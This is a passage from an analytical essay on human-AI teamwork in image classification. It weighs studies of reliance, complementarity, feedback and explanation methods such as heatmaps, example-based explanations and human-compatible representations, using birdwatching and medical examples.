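Maia without a strong partner scored only 40% against Leela's hand-and-brain team, so being weak was not enough to make a good partner. Matching Maia's strength was not enough either, since strong partners designed for Maia lost when the researchers paired them with a conventional engine of about the same strength as Maia but a very different style. When the weak partner imitated one of 23 individual players, the look-ahead engine still usually won, but its median score fell to 53.3%.

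No people played in these experiments, so the results apply to human teams only as far as Maia resembles a human player. But they do count against a strict reading of Premise 3. The successful engines worked well with Maia because they could predict its moves, even though they never described a position to it and had no words in common with it.

### Trust and reliance

The argument's conclusion is that the mismatch harms both collaboration and trust. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people follow the right advice. A birdwatcher may highly trust a machine because its answers usually match hers, even when both are wrong. Another may distrust the machine but follow its advice because she has no alternative.

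Accuracy, the most common measure in these studies, can also hide how people use the machine's answers. Suppose two birdwatchers each judge 100 photographs, seeing the machine's answer to each one before making a final decision. Their initial answers are the same, but one always switches to the machine's answer, while the other chooses when to switch. The table gives the number of correct final answers.

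| | Photographs | Always follows | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the machine right | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Only the birdwatcher right | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both birdwatchers finish with 90% accuracy, but only the selective one can sometimes tell good advice from bad. About half of the studies therefore use two other measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's correctable errors that they correct by following the machine. It is 18 out of 18 for the birdwatcher who always follows and 14 out of 18 for the selective one. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that a person keeps when the machine is wrong. It is 0 out of 8 for the birdwatcher who always follows and 4 out of 8 for the selective one. Someone who could always tell which answer was right would score 100% on both measures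 and get 98 photographs right.

These measures require people to answer once before seeing the advice, which may make them think harder than they would at work. Twenty of the 22 studies also tested people without relevant expertise, so they provide little evidence about doctors or experienced birdwatchers.

The same errors can affect people's attitudes and behaviour differently. Anthis and colleagues found that errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI, as measured by questionnaire, more than errors on complex ones did, but participants' bids hardly differed. A drop in trust may improve people's decisions if they had been following the machine too readily.

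### Learning from feedback

One could object to Premise 3 that people learn to work with many things they do not understand. A birdwatcher who recorded a machine's mistakes would soon know how often it was wrong, without knowing anything about its features.

An overall error rate is useful because it shows her that she can accept machine B's answers and get 93% right instead of 80%. But it only shows which of the two is better in general. For the team to do better than both, she needs an error rate for each kind of case, and she has to be able to tell the kinds apart. These kinds do not have to be the machine's own categories. "Dark photographs" will do, even if the network has no feature for darkness. Feedback can therefore replace shared concepts when the errors follow some visible property, as the Marvin experiments showed, but not when they follow a pattern that people cannot see.

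People's expectations can mislead them even when the categories are visible. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of each color right. The best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, which would get an average of 72% right.

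When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. Many of the other participants gave every problem to the AI, apparently because its success on hard problems made them think it must be better at easy ones too. Participants could already tell the types of problem apart by colour, so a lack of shared categories cannot explain the mistakes.

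People may also underuse an error rate they know. Anthis and colleagues told participants what percentage of the ten diagrams the tool had got wrong. At face value, a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25, but participants bid an average of 27 and 21 cents. They may also have doubted themselves, since they had to write their own instructions for the tool, but their bids still differed much less than the error rates warranted.

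Outside experiments, feedback is usually slower and less complete. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. Rare kinds of error are also hard to learn from experience. If a machine fails on a type of picture that makes up one in 200, someone who checks 20 pictures a day will see one such picture about every ten days.

A reliable confidence score might solve some of these problems without any shared concepts. Suppose all of machine B's errors fell among the 15% of photographs for which it reported low confidence. The birdwatcher could take over for those and raise the team's accuracy to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 97%, without knowing why the scores were low. This would not work if the scores were just as high when the machine was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also note that people often misinterpret probabilities.

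## When differences between person and machine help the team

A team is worth having only if its members differ in some way. If a classifier made exactly the same mistakes as the birdwatcher, consulting it could never correct her. But if each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of photographs, so together they could in principle get 96% right. This is a serious objection to the argument that the semantic gap harms teams, because closing it completely might remove the main reason to consult the machine.

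The strength of the objection depends on whether people and networks make mistakes on different cases, and whether the person can tell which of the two is right.

### Measuring the gain

In the simplest measure of loss, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the average loss is the error rate. Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity by comparing the average losses of the team, the human and the AI:

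L(team) < min[L(human), L(AI)]

The two birdwatchers in the reliance example each judged 100 photographs with a machine's advice. Alone, each birdwatcher would have made 20 errors and the machine 10. With the advice, each made 10, so both did better than they would have done alone, but neither team achieved complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why doing better than the person alone is a weak test. Anyone with a more accurate machine can pass it by accepting every answer, and it is then unclear why a person should be involved, unless for ethical or legal reasons.

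Complementarity has limits as a measure of a team. Two very poor partners can achieve it and still get most cases wrong, and the definition leaves out the time and effort a team puts into a small gain. Measuring it also requires knowing the right answers, so it cannot help the birdwatcher decide about the photograph in front of her.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which compares the team with the better of the two answers on each case, not with the better partner overall. At least one partner was right on 98 of the 100 photographs, so the team would have to make fewer than two errors. A team that always picks one of the two answers cannot do this, because both answers are wrong on the other two photographs. It would need answers that neither partner gave, as when two people count 40 and 60 birds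 and settle on the true number, 50. For teams that choose between labels, the stricter standard is useful mainly as an upper limit on the team's accuracy.

### Partly independent errors

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly the judgements of people and networks correlate. The study distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees, and 145 people and five CNNs sorted the resulting 4,800 images into 16 categories. A statistical model combined the answers and confidence ratings of two people, two networks, or one of each. The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

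A low correlation makes a second opinion more valuable. Suppose that a classifier's score for the right category is higher than its scores for the wrong ones by an average of a, and that the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ. The strength of its signal is a/σ. If two equally good classifiers have a correlation of ρ, the best combination of their scores has a strength of

(a/σ) × √[2 / (1 + ρ)]

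A second classifier adds nothing at a correlation of 1, but it makes the signal 8% stronger at 0.7 and 20% stronger at 0.4. A network therefore helps a person more than a second, equally good person would.

This advantage disappears if one partner is much weaker. In the general version of the formula, with error correlations of 0.4 for mixed pairs and 0.7 for same-kind pairs, the weaker partner's signal must be at least about 79% as strong as the other's. Below that, the stronger partner would do better with another of its own kind. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only within a fairly narrow range of abilities. Even if human and network errors were uncorrelated, the weaker partner would still need about 42% of the other's signal.

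The combination also relied heavily on confidence. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs got 74.8% right when the model used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, and 63.6% when it did neither. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) applies a similar method to language models, which can predict the results of neuroscience studies better than people can. People can still improve a team with these models if their confidence reflects how often they are right and they find different cases difficult than the models do.

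Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used differences between human and AI errors to build a better team. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, labels from ordinary online workers, and 13 networks trained on such labels. Every network was more accurate than the workers. One network got 85.0% right and a worker 81.9%. Both were wrong on 4.2% of the pictures, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been unrelated. When the researchers paired the same network with another that was 90.0% accurate, both were wrong on 7.7%, about five times the rate expected from unrelated errors.

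The human-AI team used the network's answer unless its confidence was 0.6 or lower, in which case it used the person's. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1%. With the best available second network in the person's place, accuracy rose to only 87.3%. The person was less accurate than the second network but helped more, because the person made different mistakes from the first network.

Some of those differences may have little to do with how people see. A majority vote of three workers was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% for one worker, so many individual errors were probably slips or guesses that other workers did not repeat. Even a machine that used the same features as people would avoid many of these errors.

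### How often advised people succeed

In both of these studies, a formula combined the answers. The results are much less encouraging when a person receives the advice and decides. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect by Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

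The average combines results that differed widely by type of task. When choosing between fixed options, teams did worse than the better partner alone, with an effect of −0.27. When creating something, such as a text or a picture, they did better, with an effect of 0.19, though this estimate came from only 34 effects and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

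Relative ability mattered even more. Teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same design and a machine that was 73% accurate in both. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the machine. They judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the machine, still below the machine's 73% alone.

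Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Another, simpler reason may be that people tend to favour their own answers. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this tendency would hurt the team's performance mainly when the machine was the better partner.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Teams performed 0.31 worse than the better partner when participants saw explanations of the machine's answers but not the right answers,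 and 0.30 better when they saw both. The 0.30 estimate is based on 24 effects, and its plausible range includes zero. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

More capable machines have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI. The agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers by October 2026, though the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 171 effects, because few experiments also tested the machine alone. Teams did better where person and machine handled different parts of a task. This is an association, but it makes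 sense, because a person with a separate part does not have to judge between two answers to the same question.

### Which answer the person keeps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state formally what that judging has to achieve. Consider yes-or-no decisions, and suppose that the person never changes an answer that the machine agrees with. The team's results can then differ from the machine's only where the person overrules it, and from the unaided person's only where the person switches. The team therefore beats both if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

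- When the person overrules the machine, the person is right more often than not.
- When the person switches to the machine's answer, the machine is right more often than not.

The selective birdwatcher in the earlier example switched to the machine's answer on 18 of the photographs that only one partner got right, and the machine was right about 14 of them. She overruled it on eight more and was right about four. She met the second condition but just missed the first, so her team only equalled the machine. If she had correctly overruled it once more, the team would have achieved complementarity.

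These conditions follow almost directly from the definition and give no method for meeting them. Ferrario summarises a related result by Donahue and colleagues, which assumes that the team's error rate on each kind of case lies between those of its members. Under that assumption, complementarity is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if each partner's error rate is the same for all kinds. The partners therefore need to differ in which kinds of case they get wrong, not only in overall accuracy.

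Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical studies in which doctors and other professionals gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Three of the seven teams achieved complementarity. The table compares a team that did not achieve it with one that did.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine right: person switched | 46 | 827 |
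| Only the machine right: person did not switch | 238 | 251 |
| Only the person right: person kept the answer | 202 | 954 |
| Only the person right: person gave it up | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy of person alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of machine alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of team | 77% | 80% |

In all four failures, the machine was more accurate than the people, and the first condition was the one that failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, people kept about 85% to 91% of their right answers when the machine was wrong, so they were not giving in to it. The problem seems instead to be that they rejected between 59% and 84% of the right advice that contradicted them. The radiologists who judged the knee scans lost far more by ignoring the machine than by following it. Giving an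 answer first may have made people more attached to it. The AI system was simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four failures.

### Agreement on easy cases, help on hard ones

People may ignore good advice because the machine has contradicted them on cases they felt sure about. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models such a team mathematically. In the model, the person always keeps an answer they are confident about. When unsure, they follow the machine with probability 1 − d, where d is the share of confident cases on which the machine disagrees with them. Suppose a birdwatcher is sure about robins but unsure about sparrows. If the machine disagrees with her about one robin in ten, she will take its advice on 90% of the sparrows.

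The team's loss is

L(team) = L(sure, person) + L(unsure, machine) + [L(unsure, person) − L(unsure, machine)] × d

where each loss counts in proportion to the size of its group. The first term is the person's errors on confident cases, which the machine cannot change. The second is what the team would lose on unsure cases if the person always followed the machine, and the third is the cost of the advice the person ignores.

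Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the person errs on 5% of confident cases and 40% of unsure ones. One machine errs on 20% of the unsure cases and disagrees with the person on 10% of the confident ones. The team's error is

½ × 5% + ½ × [20% + (40% − 20%) × 0.10] = 13.5%

A second machine errs on only 15% of the unsure cases but disagrees on 50% of the confident ones:

½ × 5% + ½ × [15% + (40% − 15%) × 0.50] = 16.25%

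The second machine is better at the cases where the person needs help, but it makes a worse team. It would make a better team only if it disagreed on fewer than 28% of the confident cases.

Engineers would like to train one model that agrees with people on confident cases and makes few errors on unsure ones. Amin and colleagues prove that pursuing the first goal can greatly harm the second. As a model nears its maximum agreement on confident cases, each further reduction in disagreement adds more errors on unsure cases than the last. The proof covers a simple type of model and assumes that changes which improve agreement also worsen performance on unsure cases.

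A capable machine may avoid most of this trade-off. The person in the example is right about 95% of the confident cases, so a machine that was always right would disagree with the person on only 5% of them. The trade-off is more serious when people are often confidently wrong, or when a model is too limited to learn both groups well.

As a remedy, Amin and colleagues propose training two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers on cases they feel sure about, and the other learns the right answers to cases they find hard. For each new case, a program shows the advice of whichever model has the higher confidence, so it requires no information about how sure the person is.

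Both tests simulated the team's decisions, one using invented college applications and the other using WoofNette, a set of real photographs of five everyday objects and five kinds of dog. For WoofNette, a pilot study with 4,644 human labels for 500 pictures supplied typical errors and levels of confidence. A program used these to generate the person's answers and then applied the reliance formula. The simulated person was 65.1% accurate alone, 69.1% with an ordinary model, 70.9% with a single model trained for team performance, and 75.1% with the two-model system.

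By the formal definition, however, the best of these teams did not achieve complementarity. The two-model system was 82.6% accurate alone, so adding the simulated person lowered its accuracy. The team using the single model trained for team performance did achieve complementarity, since that model was only 65.0% accurate alone. The simulation also assumed the reliance formula, so it cannot show that real people follow it.

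The first model learns from people's answers, including their mistakes, so it would tend to agree with a doctor who is confidently wrong. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident people always ignore its advice, but a real doctor might have reconsidered if the model had disagreed.

### Different errors and different vocabularies

The errors of a person and a machine can differ even when both could describe a case in the same words. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (videos that a neural network has altered). They then saw a machine's prediction and could change their minds. The videos came with labels for seven visible properties, such as blurriness, darkness and a flickering face. For each property, Guo and colleagues calculated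 how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by learning it in addition to someone's answer:

gain = R(answer and property) − R(answer)

R is the best average score anyone could achieve with that information. A large gain means the answer left useful information unused. Of the seven properties, the flickering face offered the largest gain over people's answers and the smallest over the machine's. Seeing the machine's prediction reduced the gain for people, but much of it remained.

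This does not prove that the network had a feature for flicker, because it may have detected something correlated with flicker. But anyone can understand "the face flickers", so the machine could correct people here without using a concept unfamiliar to them. One sentence of advice might have helped them more than the prediction alone did.

Different features do not help the team when the person and the machine give the same answer, because the team cannot use one answer to correct the other. In the odd-one-out experiments, for example, people and VGG-16 often chose the same object based on different dimensions.

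The two kinds of difference are hardest to separate when a machine is right because it uses a pattern people cannot see. The team then has a chance to correct the person's error, but the person has more difficulty recognising that the machine is right. Formulas like those of Steyvers and Liu avoid this problem because they need only the two answers and a measure of confidence. This may partly explain why formulas outperformed both the person and the machine, while advised people usually did not. It is probably not the only reason, since people also cling to their first answers and rarely get feedback. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, adding explanations made no significant difference.

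The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. Using different features can help a team if it leads to different errors, and only does harm when the person cannot tell which of two conflicting answers to keep. Training a model to group objects as people do, as AligNet does, could remove useful differences along with harmful ones. Telling people to look for a flickering face would instead improve their judgement without changing the machine's.

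## Explanations by highlighted regions and similar examples

When a person and a machine disagree, an explanation of the machine's answer might help the person decide which answer to keep. The two most common kinds of explanation for pictures are heatmaps, which colour the regions that counted most towards the label, and example-based explanations, which show training pictures that the network represents in a similar way. Neither needs a word for a network feature, but the person has to work out what mattered about the region or the similar pictures.

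### What a heatmap leaves out

Grad-CAM, a widely used method for making heatmaps, works on a late layer of an image classifier. In the network ResNet-34, this layer divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and holds 512 numbers for each cell, one for each pattern it can detect there. Grad-CAM estimates how much a small increase in each pattern would raise the label's score, and uses these estimates as weights:

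heat of a cell = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

The a's are the cell's numbers and the w's are the weights. A program then stretches the 49 results over the picture and colours them.

Suppose the first pattern is streaks, with a weight of 0.4, and the second is brown, with a weight of 0.2. A cell over a sparrow's breast with a value of 2 for streaks and 1 for brown has a heat of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A cell with 0 for streaks and 5 for brown also has a heat of 1. The breast looks equally red in both heatmaps, because the sum doesn't show which pattern mattered. A birdwatcher who knows that song sparrows have streaked breasts will probably assume the streaks did.

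Other methods define a pixel's heat differently but lose the same information. Extremal perturbation searches for the small share of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence. The experiment in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) related each pixel's value to the probability that the pixel helped the machine reach a particular answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a formal argument that people's intuitions influence what they learn from an explanation, so pictures are a poor choice for testing whether the explanation itself taught them anything.

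### Heatmaps against similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested both kinds of explanation on 320 online participants. Each participant saw 30 test pictures with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and judged whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. One group's heatmaps came from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

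| | Everyday categories (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

For everyday categories, similar pictures were significantly better than Grad-CAM, while the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another. For dog breeds, no explanation helped, and two of them, similar pictures and extremal perturbation, made people significantly worse.

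The mix of pictures was unusually hard. A third had the right label, a third had an ordinary mistake, and a third were adversarial examples. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dogs.

The researchers also estimated how the teams would do on natural pictures in their usual proportions. For everyday categories, a program that accepted or rejected labels by their confidence alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But people who saw the conspicuous-object heatmap also beat the program by several points, although that heatmap contained no information about the classifier. They tended to reject more labels, which helped them catch mistakes. A better score with a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the person understands the classifier.

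On natural pictures of dogs, the program scored 81.1%. People with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse, but those with similar pictures reached 82.9%. The similar pictures seem to have lowered accuracy mainly on the adversarial examples, where they often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one. People who could not tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter took the resemblance as confirmation.

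Developers often score a heatmap by whether its hottest point falls on the object, but a heatmap can highlight the right dog without helping people identify its breed. In this trial, these scores barely predicted people's accuracy, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

### What Merlin's users wanted

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, heard the same complaint from birdwatchers. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. A common remark about the heatmaps was "It's just highlighting the bird". Participants wanted the heatmaps to highlight a few field marks, as a human birder would. Many also found example-based explanations easy to understand but uninformative, because they didn't show which features the app had used.

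One participant found a heatmap helpful. Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, and the heatmap did not highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes them, which seemed to explain the mistake. But Kim and colleagues had drawn the heatmap themselves, without access to Merlin's network, and had told participants this, so the heatmap contained no evidence about why Merlin made the mistake.

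Before participants saw any mock-ups, they mostly asked practical questions about how confident the app was, when it tended to fail and how to give it better photographs. After seeing the mock-ups, many also hoped to learn to identify birds without the app. Fourteen of the 20 preferred the explanation that puts boxes around parts of the bird and pairs them with similar parts of other birds. They said birders think and teach each other this way. However, people may prefer an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

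### Matching parts of pictures

A larger trial tested an explanation much like the participants' favourite. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare pictures patch by patch. The version whose users judged bird labels most accurately has four steps:

1. Find the 50 training pictures most similar to the new one as a whole.
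2. Divide the new picture into 49 patches and find the matching patch in each of the 50 pictures.
3. Rank the 50 pictures again by their five most similar pairs of important patches.
4. Answer with the most common label among the top 20.

The user sees up to five of the pictures that support the answer, with boxes linking the matched patches. The classifier used these comparisons to reach its answer, so the explanation is faithful, whereas a heatmap calculated after the decision may not be.

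The study had 709 participants, who again judged whether a label was right. This time half the labels were right. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for birds.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 |
| Similar whole pictures | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| Matched patches | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 |

People who saw whole pictures similar to the new one accepted about four in five of the AI's labels, although only half were right. Such pictures are chosen to resemble the new one, so they look similar even when the label is wrong. Matched patches made people more sceptical, so they rejected some correct labels but also many more wrong ones.

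The groups worked with different classifiers and saw different pictures, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference. A fairer comparison is with people who saw the matched-patch classifier's pictures without the boxes. They scored 65.7%, so the boxes seem to have added about four points. For everyday categories, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who did best, at 81.6%, had no explanation.

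The boxes may have helped partly because some of them marked background or uninformative patches, which the researchers suspect made people doubt the label. They also built a version that had to compare five parts a birdwatcher would use, such as the beak and tail. Its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 83.3% when the classifier chose its own patches, so the patches that worked best for the classifier were not simply the ones a person would pick.

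Better explanations did not produce the most accurate team. Nguyen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the machine classified the birds it was confident about and people judged the rest. The team using matched patches would be right 86.3% of the time, compared with 87.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 alone.

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let users of the same classifier choose which patches it compared, so that they could correct a poor selection. In their example, the classifier misclassified a cardinal as a summer tanager until the user included the beak. Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning made 1,400 decisions about birds. They were right 73.6% of the time when they could choose the patches and 72.7% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

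How people interpreted the classifier's response may explain why the option did not help more. When the original label was wrong, people rejected it 65.4% of the time if changing the patches produced the right label, but only 52.6% of the time if the label stayed the same. They apparently took an unchanged label as confirmation, though a classifier can make the same mistake from several sets of patches. Most of the birds were also large and in the centre of the picture, so the classifier's attention may have needed little correction.

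### Highlighted words

A highlighted word is less ambiguous than a highlighted patch of feathers, because the reader knows what the word means. If ambiguity were the main problem with heatmaps, highlighting should work better in text. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* describes a test of this with reviews of beer and books. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative, with advice from a language model that was right 84% of the time, about as often as people were. The researchers highlighted the words that most influenced the model's answer, as estimated by LIME, a method that removes words from a review and measures how the answer changes.

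For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The highlights made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But on book reviews, people who saw highlights did about five percentage points better when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes in that set, which may have taught them to be careful.

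The researchers also highlighted words for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People followed the doubtful advice less often, but were not significantly more accurate overall. Replacing the model's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher did not significantly improve accuracy either. Ambiguity therefore cannot be the whole problem. Evidence for an answer makes it more persuasive, and a model can highlight some evidence for nearly any answer it gives.

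This may also explain why earlier studies were more favourable. The paper lists eight comparisons in which people did better with explanations, and in every one the machine alone did better than the team. The explanations may have helped simply by making people accept more of the machine's answers.

### When the explanation does not fit the answer

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this with 136 people in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They used a short bird test to divide participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice was right for six birds and wrong for six, and each set of six had three correct explanations and three incorrect ones. One group read descriptions of features such as a yellow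 belly and a grey head. The other saw the three training pictures most similar to the new one. The researchers counted these pictures as a correct explanation if all three showed the species the system had named, and incorrect if at least two did not.

Non-experts who saw pictures identified 49.3% of birds correctly when the explanations were correct and 36.7% when they were incorrect. With descriptions instead of pictures, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. Mismatched pictures made non-experts less likely to take correct advice, which is reasonable because the pictures showed three birds of the wrong species.

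The experts' results are more worrying. When their first answer was right and the system's was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the pictures did not match the system's label, but only 29% of the time if all three pictures showed the wrong species the system had named. The difference is partly due to how the researchers defined a correct explanation. In about 60% of the cases where both the advice and the pictures were "incorrect", the pictures showed the true species and so supported the expert's answer.

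This is a problem for designers, because a set of pictures that accurately reflects a network's mistake can do more harm than one that contradicts it. The experts as a group still did better with the system than the experts or the system did alone, but the system was right only half the time, so it was easy to outperform.

Later work adds only a little. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's preference for verbal or visual information also affects their decisions, but it has the same design and number of participants as the earlier study and is probably not an independent replication. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a separate experiment on architectural styles, in which incorrect written explanations harmed the team's performance and left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. Merlin's users had also worried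 about this, because some wanted to learn from the app.

### Neighbours that change what people see

Seeing similar pictures can affect a person's own judgement even when nobody offers them as a reason to agree. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people whether each of 60 pictures was about baseball, and whether a classifier would say it was. After the first 20 pictures, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours according to the network, while the other did not.

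The neighbours made people better at predicting the classifier's answers. In the last block of 20 pictures, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for the others. A score of 14.3 is modest, because the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

At the same time, people's own accuracy at recognising baseball fell from 98.9% before they saw any neighbours to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. The researchers had deliberately chosen many pictures whose neighbours belonged to the other category, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. It still matters for a team, because a person who begins to see a picture as the network does is less able to correct the network's mistakes.

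### Training the network on human similarity

All these explanations leave the network's features unchanged. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) instead changed the representation used to select the examples. They reasoned that a similar case can help a person only if the person also finds it similar.

Liu and colleagues trained a single network both to give answers and to find pictures that people see as similar, which are used to illustrate those answers. They rejected training a second network to find the pictures, because its choices would have no connection with how the first network decided, and would serve to persuade rather than explain.

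They first collected human judgements. Online workers saw a reference picture and two others, and chose the one that looked more like the reference. Eighty workers made 4,000 such choices about butterflies and moths, and 100 workers made 2,000 about chest X-rays. Training then reduced the quantity

λ × [−Σ log p(right label)] + (1 − λ) × Σ max(0, d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, other) + 1)

The first sum penalises the network for giving the right label a low probability. In the second, d is the distance between two pictures' representations. If the chosen picture is at a distance of 3 from the reference and the other is at 2.5, the penalty is 3 − 2.5 + 1 = 1.5. The penalty is zero when the chosen picture is closer than the other by at least 1. The number λ sets the balance between the two goals and was 0.5 in the main experiments.

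To test the result, Liu and colleagues gave new participants a picture to classify and one example from each category, either a butterfly and a moth or a healthy X-ray and one with pneumonia. They did not show the network's answer. Some participants saw the examples nearest to the picture in the new representation, some saw the nearest in an ordinary representation trained only on labels, and some saw random examples. The table gives the percentage of pictures that people classified correctly.

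| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary representation | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Human-compatible representation | 95.3 | 79.1 |

The paper's headline gains of 17.8 and 13.2 percentage points are over random examples. The gains over the ordinary representation were 34.8 and 15.3 points, and this comparison is the better measure of the effect of closing the gap.

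The ordinary network classified 97.5% of the insects correctly by itself, yet people did worse with its examples than with random ones. A network that learns only to separate two categories can put pictures close together for reasons that people cannot see. If a person is shown a butterfly, the network's nearest moth may then look more like it than the nearest butterfly does, and a person who picks the better match will choose the wrong answer.

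When people directly compared examples from the same category, they only slightly favoured the new network's. They judged its butterfly or moth to be the closer match 53.2% of the time, and its X-ray 51.6% of the time, which could be chance. The large gain in accuracy therefore probably depended on the contrast between the two categories' examples. A simulation supports the idea that human judgements mattered. Compared with ordinary training, training on similarity choices derived from the labels alone led to worse decisions. Training on human-like choices between pictures of the same category led to better decisions, even though those choices contain no information about the label.

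This experiment comes close to the direct test of the semantic gap because it changed how the network measured similarity while keeping the task and display the same. It is good evidence that a mismatch between the network's measure of similarity and people's can harm people's decisions. But it measured only accuracy. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment did not test whether they would have relied on the network more appropriately or trusted it more.

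People also did worse than the ordinary network, which got 97.3% of the X-rays right, compared with 79.1% for people given the best examples. Those people had no medical training, and neither did the workers who judged which X-rays looked alike. Radiologists might judge similarity differently, and might gain less from examples that match a layperson's judgment.

Liu and colleagues also tried pairing the nearest example of the network's predicted category with the farthest example of the other category. This raised people's accuracy on X-rays to 90.0%, but the researchers advise against using it in practice. The contrast steers people towards the network's answer without showing them what it is, and would do so just as strongly when the network was wrong.

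## Models that decide through named attributes

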